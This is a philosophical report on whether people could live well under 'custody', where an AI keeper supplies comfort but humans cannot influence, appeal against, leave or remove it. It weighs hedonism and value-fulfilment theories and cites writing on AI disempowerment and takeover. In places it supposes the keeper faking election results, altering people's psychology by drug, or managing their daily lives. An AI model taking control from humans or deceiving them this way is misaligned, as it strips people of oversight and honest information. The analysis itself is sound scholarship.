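# Value fulfilment, agency and wellbeing in a comfortable life without power

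## The comfortable powerless life and the question it raises

Wellbeing is how well a life goes for the person who lives it. Philosophers have disagreed since Plato about what it consists of. Some say pleasure, some say getting what one wants, and others say success in what one cares about, or goods like knowledge and friendship that improve a life whether or not the person wants them. For most lives the disagreement makes little practical difference, because people who are healthy, loved and busy with things that matter to them usually enjoy themselves as well. It matters a great deal for a kind of life that some writers on artificial intelligence (AI) now describe, in which an AI keeps people safe, healthy and entertained, but they cannot influence it, remove it or leave. In this report, such a life is called custody, and the AI is called the keeper. A person in custody may feel perfectly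 well, but whether their life is going well depends on which theory of wellbeing is right.

### What the word covers

Wellbeing, also called "welfare" or "prudential value", is the value a life has for the person living it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* illustrates "for the person" with a Vermeer painting, whose serenity is a kind of goodness but does not benefit the painting. Wellbeing can be negative, as it is for a person in unending agony, and it can be assessed for a single afternoon or a whole life. Doctors mostly use the word to mean health, which is at most one part of wellbeing.

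Happiness is the concept most easily confused with wellbeing. Jason Raibley (2013) observes in *Values, Agency, and Welfare* that English speakers mostly use "happiness" for a passing mood or for a longer emotional condition, like that of someone who is at last content both at home and at work. He grants that nobody who is mostly unhappy could be doing exceptionally well. This leaves open whether doing well consists only in feeling content. Anyone who simply defines wellbeing as contentment has decided the question of custody before examining it.

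Raibley uses a similar test to separate wellbeing from morality and from meaning. If wellbeing were the same as virtue, no wicked person could flourish and no good person's life could go badly for them. If it were the same as meaning, a richly meaningful life could not be improved, but a meaningful life with constant migraines plainly could be. Wellbeing also differs from what makes a life enviable or admirable, since people envy others for all sorts of things, including the century they live in.

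Holding people in custody without their consent might be wrong even if they thrive. The Stanford entry says that a theory of wellbeing has no direct moral implications, so one can hold a very demanding view of what is good for people and still forbid anybody to force it on them. Whether people did well or badly in custody would therefore not show, by itself, whether the keeper had wronged them.

### Four theories in outline

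Hedonism is the theory that wellbeing consists only in the balance of pleasant over unpleasant experience. Jeremy Bentham, its best-known modern defender, measured each experience by how intense it was and how long it lasted. If hedonism is true, who runs the town affects a resident's wellbeing only through the feelings it causes.

According to the desire satisfaction theory, a person's life goes well to the extent that they get what they ultimately want over the course of it. A desire is satisfied when the wanted thing happens, whether or not the person then feels content. If a woman wants to help govern her town and falsely believes that she is helping to govern it, her desire is not satisfied.

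In *How Theories of Well-Being Can Help Us Help*, Valerie Tiberius bases well-being on what people value rather than what they want. To value something is to have a stable pattern of desire, emotion and judgement towards it, and to treat it as a reason for action and a measure of how one's life is going. According to her value fulfilment theory, a person's life goes well to the extent that they fulfil appropriate values over time. Appropriate values are, roughly, those that suit the person's emotions, that they endorse on reflection and that they can fulfil alongside one another.

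Agential theories start from the idea that a person is someone who acts. In Raibley's version, agential flourishing, a person fares well to the degree that they resemble a model of robustly functioning agency. Such an agent is guided by their values, succeeds in acting on them, and has drives and emotions that align with them.

PhilPapers' *Well-Being* defines a theory as subjective if something can be good for you only when you have a favourable attitude towards it, or would have one under idealised conditions. Objective theories drop that requirement. The standard example is an objective list, on which friendship or knowledge benefits even people who care for neither. Desire satisfaction and value fulfilment are subjective theories, and hedonism arguably is too. Raibley wants to keep the subjectivity of a theory built on values, although he adds hard-wired emotional responses and fixed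 drives, which nobody chooses.

Tiberius describes a trade-off between the two approaches: the more closely a theory follows a person's actual psychology, the less wellbeing looks like an ideal worth aiming at, but the further it departs from that psychology, the less reason the person has to care about wellbeing. Custody is a difficult case for both approaches. If self-government is on an objective list, everyone in custody loses something, including a man who has never voted and finds politics tedious. If the theory is subjective, he loses less than his politically minded neighbour, which raises the question of what happens to her loss if she stops minding.

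Theories can also approve of the same life for different reasons. A hedonist and a desire theorist might both say that pleasant experiences make lives good, the hedonist because they are pleasant and the desire theorist because people want them. In a free and prosperous town, this difference matters only in theory. If the town loses its freedom but stays prosperous, the two reasons start to lead to different judgments about how good its residents' lives are.

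### Where the case comes from

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe how people could lose power even if no AI ever seized it. People influence firms and governments partly because both need their labour, and that influence shrinks as AI takes over the work. In the milder outcome, which they call relative disempowerment, people keep considerable wealth. Crime falls, public services improve, AI companions and therapists are common, and citizens may still vote but no longer influence the real decisions. Two later works describe similar futures. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) includes, among its routes to disaster, a future in which humans are numerous and prosperous but have permanently lost any influence over the direction of civilisation. *Moral Attitudes of Sentient ASI towards Humanity and Implications for AGI Development* (2026) presents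 a more positive view. Its appendix classes a "benevolent dictator", an AI that governs people for their own benefit, as a good outcome, and describes a zoo or Garden of Eden where people live "happily and fulfilled". Such people might be happy, but theories of wellbeing differ on whether they could also be fulfilled. Ruxandra Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, quotes an employee of a large AI company who expects a hopefully benevolent AI to rule and considers this much better than his greatest fear, that everyone might die. She reports that many people in San Francisco think likewise, though she had lived there for only three weeks. The employee's comparison doesn't show that people would live well under such rule, because a life can be much better than death and still go rather badly.

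No such keeper exists, and people who think hard about advanced AI disagree about whether one ever will. The forum post *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* argues that something like custody is likely. A superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than any human, would have no use for human labour, so it would have no reason to mistreat people as a by-product of exploiting them, as happens to farm animals. Looking after them would take very little of its resources, so a slight regard for their welfare would be enough. One commenter replied that this balance is fragile, because a little less regard leads to extinction and a little more leads to real power-sharing. *But we still have horses. Why wouldn't AI keep us around?*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is bleaker. Horse numbers fell by upwards of 80 percent from their peak around 1910,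 and many of the survivors owed their lives to people who happened to love horses. The page argues that an AI humans built in a hurry would probably not care about people even that much. Kulveit and colleagues also think that disempowerment could end in extinction. Custody may well be an unlikely future, but it is still a useful test because it removes power while keeping comfort fixed, which real prisons and dictatorships seldom do cleanly.

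Custody also differs from the future Nick Bostrom (2024) describes in *Deep Utopia*, the best-known book on life after work. Bostrom supposes that people develop superintelligence safely and govern it well, but nothing practical depends on their efforts any more. According to the *Review of Nick Bostrom's Deep Utopia* (2024), AI could do almost anything better than a person could, including pursuing that person's own enrichment. A nurse in Bostrom's world loses her work because machines do it better. In custody she loses it too, and she also has no part in deciding whether machines should do it. Some of what seems bad about custody is therefore bad about Bostrom's utopia as well, so it would be a mistake to blame all of it on the keeper.

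Writers on AI mostly describe the loss as one to humanity as a whole. Kulveit and colleagues say that relative disempowerment would be an enormous loss of human potential even if the quality of life never fell below today's level. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* likewise treats the harm as a curtailment of humanity's future. That could be a very great loss without making any particular person's life worse. Philosophers disagree about whether a group can have wellbeing at all, and the question here is about individuals.

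### The terms of custody

Custody is a life in which an AI, the keeper, supplies everything material and the people supplied have no power over the arrangement, its terms or whether it continues. The keeper provides health (the best medicine there is), comfort (housing, food and safety), company (family and other people, along with any artificial companions the keeper offers) and pastimes.

People in this life lack four powers. They have no say in the rules, because nothing they propose or vote for can bind the keeper. They cannot appeal, because no court or office can reverse a decision against them. They cannot leave, because there is nowhere to live outside the keeper's rule. And they cannot remove the keeper, whether by switching it off, replacing it or rising against it. A power counts only if it works, so holding elections and ignoring the results would not give people a say.

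Delegating to machines is much less drastic than this. People delegate decisions all the time while keeping the ability to change the objectives, the rules, and who or what is in charge. The danger that *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* describes begins only when people permanently lose that ability. For example, a town that lets an AI run its buses is not in custody if it could replace the AI next year.

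The forum essay *Human Agency in a Superintelligent World* contains an argument that people's actions can still be their own under a very powerful keeper. An AI that foresees what you will do, or even carries it out for you, does not take the action away from you any more than the laws of physics do. The action is still yours if you influence it. A commenter objected that people who defer to the AI would instead be harmed because they would stop developing skills, including self-control. The objection seems right as a warning about what might happen over years, but it does not refute the original point. If a person in custody decides what to cook tonight and then cooks it, the decision was theirs. The argument does not apply to decisions that the keeper has reserved for itself.

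### Mara, and three grades of custody

Mara, an invented person, values five things: her family, her work as a nurse, a say in how her town is run, playing music, and comfort. Raibley points out that people realise values by different means: they pursue activities, look after relationships, achieve goals, and uphold principles. Mara realises some of her values by nursing, playing music, and looking after her family. To have a say in the town, she needs other people to count her voice. Comfort is different because someone else can simply give it to her.

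Then custody begins, and the keeper runs the wards and the town. Mara's old patients recover, very likely faster than before. The streets are clean and the buses come on time. She treats nobody on the wards and decides nothing about the streets. Suppose she knows all this, the supplies never fail, and at the outset she still values the same five things.

How much else she loses depends on the grade of custody.

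In open custody, people keep their private choices and lose only collective control. Mara can live with whom she likes, anywhere in the keeper's territory. She can start a band, raise her children as she sees fit, and nurse her father at home if he would rather have her than the keeper's machines. She and her neighbours can hold a meeting about the bus route, but they have no power to change it. Open custody is the grade closest to relative disempowerment.

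In menu custody, the keeper decides which options people can choose from in their private lives. Mara picks a home from the ones on offer, an instrument from the catalogue, and an evening activity from the programme. The menu may contain more than she would ever have tried on her own, but she cannot add to it. If the keeper has left out home nursing, her father gets the machines instead.

In managed custody, the keeper arranges Mara's daily life, down to when she eats, whom she sees, and what she plays and for how long. It may do this extremely well, and she may enjoy her days more than she did when she planned them, much as some people most enjoy a holiday that somebody else has booked. Unlike them, she cannot go back to making her own plans afterwards.

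*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* has a scale for effective human agency, from 0 (no meaningful influence) to 1 (strong influence). If the scale measures only influence over the keeper, all three grades score 0, and it misses most of the difference between Mara's Tuesday in open custody and her Tuesday in managed custody. A theory of wellbeing must either distinguish those two days or explain why neither is better for Mara.

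## What hedonism says, and what loss of control does to feelings

Hedonism is the theory most favourable to custody, and the argument for its verdict is short:

1. How well a life goes for a person depends only on the balance of pleasant over unpleasant experience in it.
2. A keeper can make the experience of people in custody excellent.
3. Therefore, a life in custody can be excellent for the person living it.

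If both premises are true, so is the conclusion. A hedonist can accept it and still expect most keepers to do the job badly, because the second premise is about what a keeper could do at its best. Bentham held something close to the first premise. He wrote that benefit, advantage, pleasure, good and happiness all come to the same thing, in a passage that Raibley (2011) quotes in order to dispute in *Happiness is not Well-Being*. The second premise depends on how people feel when somebody else runs their lives, as well as on the medicine, company and music on offer. Psychologists have been collecting evidence on those feelings for fifty years.

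### How it feels to have no say

A keeper needs to provide more than pleasant evenings. As Raibley notes, someone can spend a happy afternoon in a hammock while feeling completely alienated from their work, marriage and country. Mara might love tonight's concert and then lie awake wondering what the keeper will decide about her children's school. A hedonist has to count her worry as well as her enjoyment of the concert.

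Nursing homes, like custody, provide food, housing and care to people who decide very little for themselves. In *The effects of choice and enhanced personal responsibility for the aged*, Langer and Rodin (1976) suspected that some of the decline they saw in residents came from having almost no decisions to make, and that this decline might be reversible. At a home in Connecticut, the administrator held a meeting on each of two floors, stressing the residents' responsibility for themselves on the fourth floor and the staff's responsibility for them on the second. Fourth-floor residents were also given choices to make and a plant to look after, while the staff looked after the plants on the second floor. Three weeks later, the fourth-floor residents had improved more than those on the second floor in alertness, activity and general sense of wellbeing.

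The happiness figures matter most to a hedonist. *Study Langer & Rodin (1976)*, an entry in the World Database of Happiness, gives residents' average answers to a single question about how happy they were in general, on a scale that went up to 8. The average rose from 6.31 to 6.65 on the fourth floor and fell from 5.99 to 5.84 on the second. The difference between the two changes, about half a point, was statistically significant, but only 45 residents took part, roughly half of those approached. Langer and Rodin also assigned whole floors, not individual residents, to the two treatments. As Hall points out in *Hotels and houseplants*, more sunshine or kinder staff on one floor could have made the difference. Every resident also heard one of the two speeches, so the comparison cannot separate the good that choice did from the harm of hearing that the staff would take care of everything.

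The follow-up made the study famous. After eighteen months the nurses still rated the fourth-floor residents more favourably, and fewer of them had died (7 of 47, against 13 of 44 on the second floor). Rodin and Langer reported this in 1977 as a highly significant difference, but they had miscalculated. Their correction reduced the test statistic from 3.14 to about 1.74. Green (2014), a psychologist who looked up the correction, gives the p-value as .08, which means that a gap at least this large would occur about eight times in a hundred if the treatment made no difference to mortality. A study this small could easily miss a real effect, so Hall goes too far in concluding that there was none, but the deaths are not reliable evidence of one. Many people still rely on the study as a whole. *The distinctiveness of human aging II* (2026) cites it as classic work on the health benefits of giving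 residents more discretion.

In *Effects of Control and Predictability on the Physical and Psychological Well-Being*, Schulz (1976) randomly assigned 40 residents of a retirement home to four groups, three of which received visits from students. One group decided when the visits happened and how long they lasted, another knew the schedule in advance but could not change it, and a third received visits at random times. The fourth group had no visitors. Residents who controlled their visits did better than those who had random visits or none, but residents who only knew the schedule did about as well as those with control. A hedonist keeper might therefore provide much of the benefit of control just by being predictable. However, the study is only weak evidence about pleasure, and the World Database of Happiness excludes it from its findings because it used no valid measure of happiness.

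After the visits ended, Schulz and Barbara Hanusa followed the residents for up to three and a half years. They reported in 1978 that the people who had benefited declined sharply while the others stayed roughly as they were. The loss of company alone does not explain this, because the residents with random visits lost their visitors too. But each group had only about ten people, so a few illnesses could have produced much of the pattern. If the result is real, it is a bad sign for Mara, who had a say in her town and then lost it. Her distress might fade, since people often change their goals after a loss, but someone who had never had a say might not feel that distress in the first place.

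The largest body of evidence comes from a more recent review by Bradshaw, Anderson and colleagues (2023), *A Quantitative Meta-Analysis and Qualitative Meta-Synthesis of Aged Care Residents’ Experiences*, which covered 30 reports on 2,668 people. In the 18 studies whose results could be pooled, residents who felt more autonomous tended to have higher wellbeing, with a correlation of 0.33. Feeling controlled was more weakly correlated with lower wellbeing (−0.16). A correlation of 0.33 is fairly large for psychology, but it means that autonomy and wellbeing share only about 11 percent of their variation. The influence may also run the other way, because cheerful residents may find their carers more respectful. The review found only two randomised trials. Support for autonomy reduced anxiety in one and increased physical activity in the other.

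Bradshaw and colleagues' definition of autonomy includes enjoying an activity for its own sake and having one's need for closeness to other people met. Some of the correlation may therefore come from measuring good feelings twice. *The Role of Basic Psychological Needs in Well-Being During the COVID-19 Outbreak* does report similar results outside institutions, with correlations of 0.42 between satisfied autonomy and positive feelings and 0.45 between frustrated autonomy and distress.

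Nearly all the experiments concern small private choices. Langer and Rodin's residents could decide how to arrange their furniture. The World Database of Happiness' *Study Banziger & Roush (1983)* describes a later study of 40 nursing-home residents in Ohio. One group was responsible for a bird feeder, which meant telling the staff when the food ran low. The administrator told another group that "your happiness is our responsibility". None of these experiments gave residents the power to replace the administrator. They therefore give some reason to expect Mara to feel worse in managed custody, where the keeper decides when she eats, than in open custody. They provide hardly any evidence on whether open custody would feel worse than life in a free town, where many people have a vote and seldom think about it.

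### When the keeper can change the feelings themselves

In practice, this evidence brings hedonism closer to theories that treat control as good in itself. If powerlessness makes people anxious or listless, a hedonist has to count that against custody and would want any keeper to leave residents as many real choices as possible. So would someone who values self-government for its own sake. Both would agree that Mara should choose her own breakfast, though they might still disagree about the vote in her town, since it could have little effect on her mood.

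Their agreement lasts only as long as the distress does. *Clarifying Eudaimonia and Psychological Functioning to Complement Evaluative and Experiential Well-Being* says that something qualifies as a psychological need only if satisfying it directly produces good feelings and frustrating it directly produces bad ones. Autonomy may well meet this standard in people as they are now, but a sufficiently capable keeper could change human psychology so that it no longer did. It might develop a drug that stops Mara minding her lack of power and leaves her emotions otherwise intact.

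A keeper could also change Mara's beliefs. Perlmuter and Monty describe experiments on people and animals in which the mere illusion of control improved performance in a variety of tasks. Performance is different from pleasure, but suppose the illusion improves mood too. The keeper could then hold elections, ignore the results and announce whatever Mara had voted for. If Mara never found out, she would feel just as good as a citizen whose vote counted. A hedonist can object to the risk, since such secrets tend to come out and a keeper willing to lie about elections may lie about worse things. But if the deception were certain to hold, a hedonist would have no reason to prefer the real vote.

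Further studies of nursing homes could not settle this disagreement, because they measure the value of control by its effect on how people feel and function. If a keeper can keep Mara healthy and feeling equally good whether or not she has a say, there is no such effect to measure. Whether she has lost anything then depends only on the first premise.

### The experience machine

The best-known attack on the first premise is a thought experiment by the philosopher Robert Nozick. In *The Experience Machine* (1974), he describes a machine that could give you any experience you wanted, such as writing a great novel or making a friend, while you floated in a tank with electrodes attached to your brain. While inside, you would think it was all really happening. Nozick asks whether you would plug in for life, and gives several reasons for refusing. One is that people want to do certain things, not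 just have the experience of doing them. Another is that they want to be a certain sort of person. He calls someone who has spent years in the tank an "indeterminate blob", because there is no answer to whether they are brave, kind or witty.

Raibley makes the point against hedonism without using an experience machine. Suppose two people take the same pleasure in their achievements, but one of them has only imagined his. Hedonism implies that they are equally well off if their lives are otherwise alike, which many people find hard to believe.

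Most readers side with Nozick about the machine. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* reports that 84 percent of participants in one study were averse to plugging in after reading his original version, as were 71 percent in a study that used a shorter one. For decades philosophers treated this reaction as close to a refutation of hedonism. But people can refuse for reasons unrelated to what makes a life go well. They may worry about leaving their family behind, or dislike having their memory of the decision erased. They may also simply prefer the life they know, which psychologists call status quo bias.

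De Brigard (2010), in *If you like it, does it matter if it's real?*, tested this last possibility by asking 72 American undergraduates to imagine learning that they had been in an experience machine all along and could now unplug. A third of them heard nothing about their real lives, and 54 percent of these chose to leave. Another third heard that they were prisoners in a maximum-security prison, and only 13 percent chose to leave. The rest heard that they were multimillionaire artists in Monaco, and even then only half wanted to go. De Brigard concludes that the usual reaction to Nozick's machine is no evidence that people value being in touch with reality.

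His results support a weaker conclusion, that people care both about living in reality and about keeping a familiar life. Of the students who knew nothing of their real lives, little more than half chose to leave. More should have left if nearly everyone cared a great deal about living in reality, and about 84 percent should have stayed if attachment to a familiar life fully explained the reaction to Nozick's machine. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different people and different stories. The groups were also small, with about 24 students in each.

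Relationships complicate this further, because a student who unplugs loses everyone she has ever known. Weijers and Nicholls (2018), in *Freebie Problem*, suggest that status quo bias matters, but that most or all of its apparent effect may come from people's wish to keep the relationships they have. That wish would be a sensible reason to stay rather than a bias.

Weijers (2014), in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, ran several experiments to find a version of the case with fewer distortions. In his preferred version, a stranger has already spent half his life in a machine and half in reality, so neither is more familiar to him. The large majority in favour of reality disappears in this version, and Weijers argues that people's answers do not give strong evidence for or against theories that make wellbeing purely a matter of mental states. Some philosophers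 reply with what the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the expertise objection, which holds that the judgements of trained philosophers should count for more than those of survey participants. Training might well help someone ignore worries about the family left behind, but it is less clear why it would remove a preference for the familiar, since philosophers are also used to the lives they have.

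Status quo bias also has no obvious bearing on Raibley's pair of achievers, because the reader compares the two lives from outside and nobody has to give up one for the other. If the real achiever still seems better off, something else has to explain why.

### How a hedonist can reply

A hedonist can explain why people recoil from the deceived achiever and the powerless resident, even when told that nothing will go wrong. In ordinary life, people who are wrong about their achievements tend to find out, and people who lose control over their circumstances usually suffer for it sooner or later. Anyone who has learned this over a lifetime will still react out of habit when considering a thought experiment. The hedonist can then ask what is worse for Mara, who sleeps well, laughs with her children and misses nothing. If custody has harmed her, it has not done so by making any moment of her life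 feel worse.

The hedonist can also use De Brigard's reversal here. Suppose you learned that a keeper had quietly run your country since before you were born, and that it was now offering to hand over power and guaranteeing that every comfort would continue. If you would hesitate to accept, you have reason to suspect that your horror at custody is partly a horror of change.

This reply weakens the case against the first premise but does little to support it. People would have learned to recoil from losing control whether the loss was bad in itself or only through its effects, so we cannot tell which is true from the origin of the reaction. Asking for a moment when Mara feels worse is fair only if harm has to be felt, which is what the hedonist was trying to establish. An opponent can answer that Raibley's deceived achiever never had a bad moment either, but still missed out on something he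 wanted.

### Custody without deception

Even if Nozick's argument succeeds, it does not apply straightforwardly to custody, because a keeper need not deceive anyone. Mara knows that she has no say. Her father and her children are real people, and when her band plays badly, it really has played badly. In open custody she can still be brave, kind or funny, so she is not what Nozick called an "indeterminate blob". His worries about doing and being apply more to managed custody, which leaves her little to do on her own account, and to the nursing she has lost. But custody lacks the machine's most striking feature, a whole life of false belief. It also spares her the loss of every relationship, which may have moved De Brigard's students.

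People who spend much of their time in virtual worlds are in some ways a closer comparison. De Brigard (2025), in *Reality Doesn't Matter*, discusses users of Second Life, an online world, who find meaning and fulfilment there while knowing it is simulated. But they can log out, and most have some control over their lives offline, so their contentment is only limited evidence about a life with no exit.

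A hedonist could concede Nozick's point about deception and still approve of custody. The philosopher Fred Feldman has described a form of hedonism in which pleasure taken in something true is worth more than pleasure taken in something false. If that theory is right, Mara's pleasure is worth less when she celebrates the results of elections her keeper has faked. But the keeper could give her the better kind of pleasure without giving her a vote, by telling her frankly that she will never have one and then making sure she enjoys her evening.

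A test of hedonism that fits custody must therefore compare two lives that feel the same and involve no false beliefs. In one, Mara sits on the town council and plays in a band at weekends. In the other, she has no influence over the town and plays in the band most nights. Suppose she would be equally content in either. According to both Bentham's hedonism and Feldman's revision, neither life is better for her. The false beliefs in Nozick's machine give no reason to disagree, because Mara is not mistaken about anything in either life. Anyone who thinks she is better off on the council needs a reason based on what she values or what she does.

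## Wellbeing as the fulfilment of one's values

On the council, Mara succeeds at something she cares about. Without a say in the town, she lacks that success, however good her evenings with the band are. According to Tiberius's value fulfilment theory, this difference matters to Mara's wellbeing even if the two lives feel exactly alike. The theory counts pleasure too, since nearly everyone values enjoying themselves, but only as one value among several.

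### What valuing involves

Tiberius's main example is a woman who values being a parent. She makes plans that include time with her child, feels joy when they are together, and is disappointed when she misses the child's ballet recital. When she thinks about how her life is going, she considers how she is doing as a parent. Her motives, emotions and judgement are all directed toward being a parent, and they stay that way for years.

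A desire can matter much less than this. The same woman might want a window seat on the train, but she wouldn't plan her year around window seats or think her life was going worse because she got the aisle. Tiberius prefers values to desires partly because people already judge their lives by their values, which explains why they have reason to care about wellbeing. She also wants a theory that allows people to be wrong about what is good for them. Someone with anorexia may want above all to be thin, and if wellbeing is simply getting what one wants, becoming thinner seems to benefit her. Tiberius replies that thinness, as a value, competes with her health and even with staying alive, which she needs to fulfil any value. Desire theorists can say something similar by counting the other desires she will fail to satisfy, so the two theories are closer here than they first seem.

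Valuing also comes in degrees, because a person's motives, emotions and judgement don't always agree. Mara's neighbour may believe that voting matters but feel nothing when he misses an election. He values self-government less fully than she does, so custody harms him less.

### Standards of success

Anyone who values something has some standard, often a vague one, for succeeding at it. The standard may concern results, or attitudes and character, as when valuing a friend requires loyalty. Most standards are objective in the sense that believing you have met them doesn't mean you have. A father whose children dread his visits is not succeeding as a father just because he thinks they adore him.

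Mara is in the same position when she celebrates the results of a faked election. If the keeper were honest with her, Feldman's worry about false pleasures would no longer apply, but Tiberius's would, because Mara would still have no say.

For Tiberius, fulfilling a value requires both succeeding by its standards and continuing to think that those standards matter to how well one's life goes. A pianist who reaches the great concert halls after she has stopped caring about music gains less wellbeing from it than she would have when she still cared. Fulfilment therefore requires some stability in what people value, though Tiberius adds that people can also be too slow to change their values.

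Sometimes a person can keep a value but change the standard for fulfilling it. In the University of Minnesota Alumni Association's *Five quick questions for philosopher Valerie Tiberius*, Tiberius imagines one person who thinks valuing music means playing an instrument at a high level, and another who thinks it means appreciating other people's performances. A player who can no longer reach that level might do well to adopt the listener's standard. Tiberius thinks people seldom change the basic things that matter to them, but they can change how those things matter as they age or their circumstances change.

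### Core values and ways of living by them

Tiberius calls a value "core" to the degree that it is important to the person, central among their other values and valued for its own sake. Core values are often very general, so a person has to specify them by settling on particular ways of living by them. Creativity can be specified in many ways, so someone who is never going to succeed as a novelist might design gardens or teach children to draw. Self-government can be specified in only a few ways, such as voting, sitting on a council or campaigning against a bus route, all of which count as governing a town only if the outcome can bind whoever holds power. A keeper could therefore offer many ways of being creative without giving anything up, but it would cease to be a keeper if it offered an effective way of governing the town.

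Whether the band can fulfil Mara's value depends on how general that value is. Running the band by majority vote might fulfil it reasonably well if she cares about deciding things together with other people, but not if she cares about sharing in the decisions that shape everyone's lives. Which description is right depends only on her own psychology, for instance on whether she still feels shut out after a good band meeting. A keeper would be tempted to describe people's values in whatever way made them easiest to satisfy.

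### Which values count

Fulfilling a value benefits a person, on this theory, only so far as the value is appropriate. A review of Tiberius's 2018 book *Well-Being as Value Fulfillment* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews sets out three conditions:

- The value suits the person's desires and emotions. A man who became a lawyer to please his father, and dreads every Monday, values something that does not suit him.
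- The person endorses it on reflection. A gambler may love poker and still think, on a quiet morning, that it adds nothing to his life.
- The person can fulfil it together with their other values over time. Tiberius's example is Joe, a gay evangelical Christian whose church rejects his sexuality. If he values both the church and a satisfying romantic relationship, he is in trouble, although either might suit him well by itself.

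All three conditions concern how a value fits with the rest of the person. A friend can tell Mara that her obsession with money is crowding out everything else she cares about, but not that money is the wrong thing to value. The view therefore implies that a man who devotes his life to counting blades of grass, or a contented slave, could in principle be doing well, which many people find hard to accept.

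The reviewer is also unsure what role emotions play in the theory. Suppose a strong-willed ascetic achieves everything she judges worthwhile, despite constant resistance from her own feelings. She is doing well if emotions matter only because they help people to succeed, but not if they are the basis of what she values. Depression raises a similar difficulty, since a person who values nothing has no values she could fail to fulfil, yet her life is surely going badly. The reviewer suggests that her emotional nature includes an unmet need to care about something.

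In *Pain, Depression, and Goal-Fulfillment Theories of Ill-Being* (2022), Tiberius and the psychologist Colin DeYoung argue that a theory of this kind can account for such basic evils if it draws on psychology. Tiberius and Raibley's more recent version of the theory suggests another answer. They hold that prizing things wholeheartedly is directly good for a person, in addition to the good of realising them, according to the University of Kansas' *New philosophical theory of personal well-being introduced in latest ‘Oxford Handbook’* (2026). On this view, someone in custody who had stopped caring about anything would lack a good, even though she had no unfulfilled values. That explains why her life is not going well, but perhaps not why it is going badly.

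### Weighing values together

Tiberius illustrates the weighing of values with Bob, a father whose main values are meaningful work and family life. Like most working parents, he finds that each takes time from the other. Tiberius argues that abandoning one to devote himself to the other would probably leave him worse off. If both matter a great deal to him, moderate success in each may add up to more than complete success in one. Extra hours also bring diminishing returns, since working all the time often doesn't lead to progress. His other values, such as health and enjoyment, would probably suffer too if he spent all his time on one thing.

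Values are even harder to weigh because they depend on one another. One person might value running marathons only as a means to fitness, while another values playing the piano as her way of valuing music. If a keeper takes away the marathons but provides an equally good route to fitness, the runner may lose little. If the keeper takes away the piano, the pianist would lose more, unless she can find another way of valuing music.

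A keeper would settle Bob's conflict by abolishing his job. He would have all day for his children and, unlike a man who resigns today, would not have to worry about money. But much of Tiberius's reasoning still applies. A tenth hour with the children probably adds less than the first. Bob would also lose his work, which he had wanted more time for and which may have supported his friendships and confidence.

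Tiberius describes the good life for a person as a set of roughly equally good lives rather than a single best one, because fulfilment comes in units too large for ranking lives by tiny gains and losses, and because people can usually fit the same values together in more than one way. For a young person, life as a teacher, a doctor or a baker might offer roughly equal fulfilment. The set changes as the person makes choices. Someone who has practised law for twenty years can no longer expect the fulfilment from medical school that they could have expected at the start. Once someone has children, almost all of the best lives open to them are ones in which those children are healthy and happy.

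It follows, in the keeper's favour, that if several careers would suit a young man equally well, closing one may do him no harm. Losing options harms him only if it removes all his best lives, or leaves him with one that suits him less well than he thought. It also follows that the same restriction can harm an established nurse like Mara much more than a twenty-year-old who has not yet chosen an occupation.

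### The three grades of custody

Tiberius lists some values that are likely to be part of any of the best lives a person could live: health, pleasure, close family ties, friendship, comfort and security. In open custody, the keeper provides or permits all of them. Someone who is now ill and poor, and has no interest in politics, would very probably gain from open custody.

Mara is a harder case. She keeps her family, her music and her comfort, with more time for the first two. Nursing is partly replaceable, because she could treat it as one way of caring for the sick and look after her father at home. But if she aimed to help people who would have suffered without her, the keeper's machines leave her very few people to help. Her say in the town's decisions has no good substitute, unless she only wanted to make decisions with other people. The theory therefore implies that under open custody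 she loses one core value and part of another, and keeps the rest.

The harm of menu custody depends on what is on the menu. A catalogue with the viola but not the clarinet does Mara no harm if she would be equally happy with either, but one without home nursing removes her last good way of caring for the sick. People also have to find out what suits them. Fabian (2022), in *A psychological-enriched version of Tiberius' value-fulfillment theory of wellbeing*, uses psychological research on the self to explain how people identify and refine appropriate values. If they do this partly by trying things nobody planned for them, a fixed menu would make this harder, even if its options were excellent.

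In managed custody, the keeper could make sure that Mara never missed a recital. But being a good parent, by most people's standards, includes judging what a child needs, and she would no longer be doing that. The same goes for friendship, music and anything else that people do well partly by using their own judgement. Comfort and health would be unaffected, but the difference between open and managed custody is still large on this theory, and would be even larger if people must realise their values through their own agency, as Raibley and Tiberius now hold.

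### "Given her personality and environment"

One phrase in Tiberius's definition could reverse much of this. She says the best life for a person is the one with the most value fulfilment she can get, "given her personality and environment". If custody is Mara's environment, her best life is the best one custody allows, and she may come very close to it.

Whether that makes Mara well off depends on how the theory measures wellbeing. It might measure how much she fulfils her values in total, or how close she comes to the best life her environment allows. *Well-being, Ill-being, and everything in between* identifies a similar problem for subjective theories in general, since it is unclear whether satisfaction contributes to wellbeing in absolute or relative terms.

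Suppose that Mara's best possible life in a free town would score 100 for value fulfilment, but she reaches only 70 because her shifts are long and the council often ignores her. In open custody her best possible life would score 60, and with the keeper's help she reaches 57. She is better off in the free town if wellbeing is measured by total fulfilment, but better off in custody if it is measured by closeness to her best possible life, since she achieves 95 percent of what is possible there and only 70 percent in the town. The numbers are invented, and Tiberius's units are too large for such precision, but the two rankings would still differ whenever custody lowered the best possible life much more than it lowered Mara's own.

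If wellbeing is measured by closeness, a person can oddly become better off by losing something she values and is doing fairly well at. Suppose that music accounts for 15 of the 60 points in the best custodial life and for 13 of Mara's 57. If the keeper banned music and nothing else changed, she would have 44 of a possible 45 points, and her wellbeing would rise from 95 percent to almost 98 percent. Giving her a vote could likewise lower her wellbeing if she used it poorly.

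Closeness still has some plausibility, because we can say that a woman in the fourteenth century lived well without counting the lack of antibiotics against her. But in saying so we seem to be praising what she made of her circumstances. If two of her children died of infections, her life would have gone better with antibiotics, even though nobody at the time could have supplied them.

Tiberius's wording gives some support to both measures. She writes of living a life "closer to this ideal", and of how much a person's life resembles it, which suggests closeness. But she also says that a life goes well "to the extent that" the person fulfils their values, and she tells anyone who wants to help a friend to consider total fulfilment over time. The best evidence for total fulfilment is that she describes illness, pain and the lack of basic resources as obstacles to wellbeing, and says that removing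 them would help people tremendously. If wellbeing were measured by closeness to the best life in one's actual environment, a destitute person who made the most of destitution would already be doing very well.

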